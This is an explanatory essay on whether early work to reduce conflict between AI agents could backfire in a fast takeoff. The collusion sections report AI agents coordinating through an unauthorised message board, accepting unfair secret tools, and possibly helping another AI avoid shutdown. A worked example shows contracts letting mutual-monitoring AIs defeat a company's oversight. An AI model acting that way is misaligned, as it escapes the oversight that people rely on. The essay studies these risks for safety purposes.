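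In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely on whatever already existed. A tracing protocol could help within minutes if the main AI companies had adopted it beforehand. A company that can pause its own agents for human approval, or undo what they have done, benefits even if no other company can. Naming a safety lead for a team of agents takes only a change of instructions. A hotline would still work if people staffed it around the clock, although AIs might act faster than officials could read the messages.

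Reputations would lose much of their value, because one AI's record may be a poor guide to the successor that replaces it a week later. New liability laws, treaties that cap the growth of AI, and the inspections needed to enforce them would come too late. Great powers might be able to make an equal deal at the start, but one side's chance of winning could pass 92% before negotiators had agreed on an agenda.

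Replacing a bad standard would also take too long. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, because the protocol that directs traffic across the internet had no way to check the false route the provider sent out. A version that can check routes exists, but Chan and colleagues report that adoption has been slow.

They also suggest that people could delay building infrastructure for abilities agents don't yet have, and note that commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements. Waiting makes sense if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff, AIs might gain that ability only weeks before they needed to settle a major dispute, so people would have to build and test these devices before any AI could make full use of them.

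## Could early conflict-reduction work make matters worse?

Work meant to stop AIs from fighting could backfire, for example by helping them cooperate against people. In a fast takeoff, people might have no time to notice the damage and undo it.

### Cooperation against humans

Suppose a company has two AIs check each other's work, and both could gain from a forbidden shortcut. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points. If only one reports the other, the one that reports gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both report, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used in the earlier tests, except that here the company wants both players to defect by reporting each other.

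If the AIs have an enforceable contract under which an AI that reports its partner gives that partner 2.5 points, reporting a silent partner earns 2.5 instead of 5. Each AI then does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Such contracts could prevent a war, but this one disables the company's oversight. Tewolde and colleagues, whose experiments found that contracts and mediators make language models cooperate, recommend using their research with caution for this reason.

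There is already some evidence of collusion. In an August 2026 report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that AI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models acknowledged that a secret tool was unfair and accepted it anyway. How often they did so depended on their goals and how the offer described the tool. A model that refuses a tool labelled unfair may accept the same tool without the label, so a test that always includes the label could miss the model's willingness to collude.

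AIs might also collude without a contract. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests that agents could come to value other agents for their own sake, because of ideas in their training text or a process similar to the evolution of human altruism. Such an AI might help another avoid shutdown even if it gained nothing.

Cooperation and collusion rely on many of the same conditions, so it is hard to improve one while limiting the other. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), collusion is easier among similar agents that meet repeatedly and have the same objectives. The paper recommends shuffling agents between groups, regularly introducing new ones, and using models from different developers. But repeated play with the same partner was one of the mechanisms that made models cooperate in Tewolde's experiments.

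The skills AIs use to avoid conflict probably can't be separated from the ones they use to collude, but people can choose where AIs get to use these skills. A company could rotate which AIs monitor one another, while letting AIs that represent rival owners build long relationships under contracts that outsiders can read. Some conflict-reduction work also does little to help AIs collude. An agreement to simulate a war, for example, is only useful to AIs that are already in a dispute. Removing spite is less clear-cut, because an AI that gains nothing from a rival's losses has less reason to report that rival.

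### Too soft or too harsh

An AI trained to avoid conflict may be easy to exploit. In the coin-dividing game described earlier, agents rewarded for both players' points did far worse than the greedy agent they faced. Other developers learn from results like that that greed works, and the exploited AI's owner has a reason to switch to a more aggressive one.

Teaching an AI to retaliate may make it too harsh. Taylor defines punitiveness as a tendency to inflict disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, and leaves open when training a model to resist exploitation would promote it. Clifton and Riché's 2020 method, "learning tit-for-tat", shows how resisting exploitation and punitiveness can become linked. Their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and punished partners that departed from the cooperative plan. But an agent usually has to infer part of its partner's strategy, so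 it could punish an innocent partner by mistake.

In the dispute over 100 units, an AI can make a demand for 60 unprofitable by refusing it slightly more than a third of the time. A punitive AI might refuse every time, which is more than deterrence requires. Each fight destroys 40 units in total, so if the rival has already locked in its demand, the first policy loses about 13 units on average and the second loses 40.

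Researchers could adapt the earlier test for vengefulness to look for punitiveness, and also try it with partners that look guilty but aren't.

Similarly, Taylor asks whether developers can improve a model's skill at cooperating without also improving its skill at escalating. This seems difficult for some skills. An AI that can predict exactly what its rival will accept is better at finding a fair deal, but also better at finding the largest demand it can win with a threat.

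### Better tools for making hasty commitments

Commitment tools could speed up the race to commit first by making blind demands more attractive. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob has already committed to demanding 60 units. Each AI believes the other's commitment only 80% of the time, and otherwise insists on half, which leads to a fight. Alice expects 44.4 units if she commits to 60 without checking whether Bob has committed, and 45.2 if she checks first, so she checks.

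If a better tool raises the chance of being believed to 95%, the blind commitment is worth 47.1 units and looking first 45.8, so Alice now commits without looking. If Bob reasons the same way, they fight and expect only 30 units each.

DiGiovanni wants cooperative commitments to advance faster than other kinds of commitment. One way to do this is to work on tools that bind both sides at once or not at all, because one side can't use them to impose a demand on the other. This only partly solves the problem, because a method for checking what an AI's code will do could verify a joint promise but also make a one-sided ultimatum more credible.

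### Cheaper conflict, higher demands

As shown earlier, if Alice and Bob agree to simulate any war, demanding 60 units without looking is always the better choice, unless the agreement discourages it.

Suppose that without the agreement, AIs clash in one dispute out of ten, and each clash destroys 40 units. The average loss is then 4 units per dispute. With the agreement, they all demand 60 and clash every time, but the two sides lose only 4 units in total in each simulated war. The agreement therefore leaves the average loss unchanged.

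It could also do harm. If one agreement in ten breaks down and the AIs fight a real war, the average loss rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 units. Real wars are then as common as before, and the AIs also bear the losses from the simulated ones.

Foreknowledge independence, discussed earlier, would prevent this. But rivals may be unable to verify that early AIs have it, so developers should be wary of telling their AIs to expect conflict to do little damage before testing how that affects the AIs' demands.

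### Side effects elsewhere in a model

Changing how a model bargains may change how it behaves in general. In the best-known example of such a spread, models trained to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Anders Cairns Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar effect from data with no obviously harmful content. After GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, 15.9% of its answers on the tests from the insecure-code study were misaligned. Further experiments suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes caused the effect.

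Thousands of examples of an AI sternly rejecting unfair offers might likewise teach a model to be suspicious or quarrelsome in other situations. This risk is one reason DiGiovanni prefers to target narrow reasoning errors. For example, training a model not to classify every even split as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) would probably have little effect on its character.

Training with a narrow target can still have broad effects, as training models to write insecure code did. Putting an explanation in a model's prompt is safer than training the model, because the explanation can be removed. Developers who do train the model can test it afterwards on subjects unrelated to bargaining.

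### Can anyone tell whether the work helps overall?

Even if researchers address all of these harms, there may be others that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni's short piece *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) describes two ways an apparently good intervention can fail. Achieving its aim might not be good overall, or the intervention might miss its aim or do greater harm elsewhere. For instance, AI safety work could make AI companies complacent, which would increase the risk of an AI takeover. Conflict-reduction work could fail in both ways. Peace among AIs might be bad for people if the AIs have joined forces against them, and a commitment tool might cause more conflicts than it prevents.

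*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) is about what people should do when they can't tell whether an action is good overall. It uses an example from Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), in which a donor chooses between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 units and granting a wish is worth 1. But saving lives might affect population growth, and therefore the chance that the world runs out of resources. The future is worth −100 units if that happens and 50 if it doesn't.

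Suppose the chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor saves the child, and no single number in that range is better supported than the others. Granting the wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 units. Saving the child is worth anywhere from −60 to 15 units. Neither choice is better across the whole range, so the donor is "clueless" about which is better.

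Bracketing means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. Here that means ignoring the future and saving the child, because 10 is more than 1. Kollin and colleagues consider two versions:

- Bottom-up bracketing removes each person for whom the better choice is unclear, then adds up the effects on everyone else.
- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the better choice is clear, and follows their verdict if they agree.

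The difference matters when an action clearly helps a group but nobody knows which member will benefit. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and either Ben or Cat 10, while the other gives Ann nothing and either Ben or Cat 20. If nobody knows whether Ben or Cat would benefit under either option, we can't tell which option is better for Ben or which is better for Cat. The bottom-up version therefore counts only the effect on Ann and favors the first option, even though the second always produces more in total. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it avoids this mistake.

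Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so someone using either one might make a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started. The paper's solution is to rule out plans that end this way before comparing the rest.

#### What bracketing would mean for conflict work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bargaining project would save 10 units in the next few years by preventing failures among ordinary AI agents. It could also raise or lower the chance of a future catastrophe worth −1,000 units by up to 5 percentage points. The project's total value is then between −40 and 60 units. Bracketing sets aside the effect on the catastrophe and counts only the 10 units, so the project would rank below one that reliably saves 12 units in an unrelated area.

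This would remove the main reason many people do conflict-reduction work, which is to prevent astronomical suffering. A catastrophic war in a fast takeoff would also harm people alive today, so bracketing wouldn't necessarily exclude everything at stake. But a comment on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that even effects on people alive today may be impossible to compare if they arise in complex, unfamiliar ways. The commenter also expects that, if effects on the far future are set aside, AI risk work would be hard to rank above the best animal welfare work.

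One reply is that some events, such as human extinction, would make the rest of the future predictable, so we can know that preventing them is good. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still not know whether our actions make such events more or less likely. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

#### The case for acting on a best estimate

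Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for trying to improve the far future. Kollin and colleagues quote them and think their confidence is unjustified. Others argue that every decision has consequences nobody has thought of, and that people still sensibly act on their best guess.

*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues that even someone who takes cluelessness seriously should give some weight to the view that things that seem good, such as avoiding nuclear war, are usually good in the long run. If cluelessness counts as zero, then a 10% chance that this view is right and a project is worth 50 units gives the project an expected value of 5. But people who accept the cluelessness argument would say the other 90% contributes an unknown amount, possibly a large negative one.

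A competition for essays against the cluelessness argument received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). In one of the best, Magnus Vinding proposes judging by degree instead of requiring one option to be better across the whole range. One possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. The bargaining project's range of −40 to 60 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 50, so it beats doing nothing by 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. But in the charity example, the same measure favours granting the wish by 0.76, which most people would find hard to accept.

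The three judges (Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni) did not significantly change their minds. All three had helped develop the arguments about cluelessness, so their verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail.

The consequences of stopping conflict-reduction work are as hard to foresee as those of continuing it, so cluelessness isn't a reason to stop. It does give us some reason to prefer projects with few ways to backfire. For example, it is much easier to imagine how a new commitment tool could make conflict worse than how removing a training reward for beating rivals could.

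### Speed and cheap precautions

Hasty commitments are especially dangerous in a fast takeoff because a single one could be permanent. Collusion would be harder to stop, since AIs would be doing more of the monitoring and people would have little time to replace them. Side effects of training could pass to several generations of successors before anyone found them. In a slow takeoff, people could learn from small failures, but an AI that is easy to exploit would have years to lose ground to competitors.

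Making a change reversible has little downside when the change only advises an AI. A developer can put the advice in a prompt or give it an expiry date. The downside is greater when rivals need to rely on a promise.

Keeping the scope narrow is usually easy too. For example, DiGiovanni notes that asking developers to preserve the option of using SPIs is less controversial than asking them to implement SPIs.

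Delaying publication makes most sense for methods that would make one-sided threats more credible, and for detailed accounts of which threats would work. Simon Friederich, whom Kollin and colleagues cite, warns that drawing attention to catastrophic risks can alert people who want to cause harm. A six-month delay would matter little in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could keep a useful safeguard from developers until it was too late. Researchers could reduce that risk by sharing the work privately with AI companies' safety teams while deciding whether to publish it.
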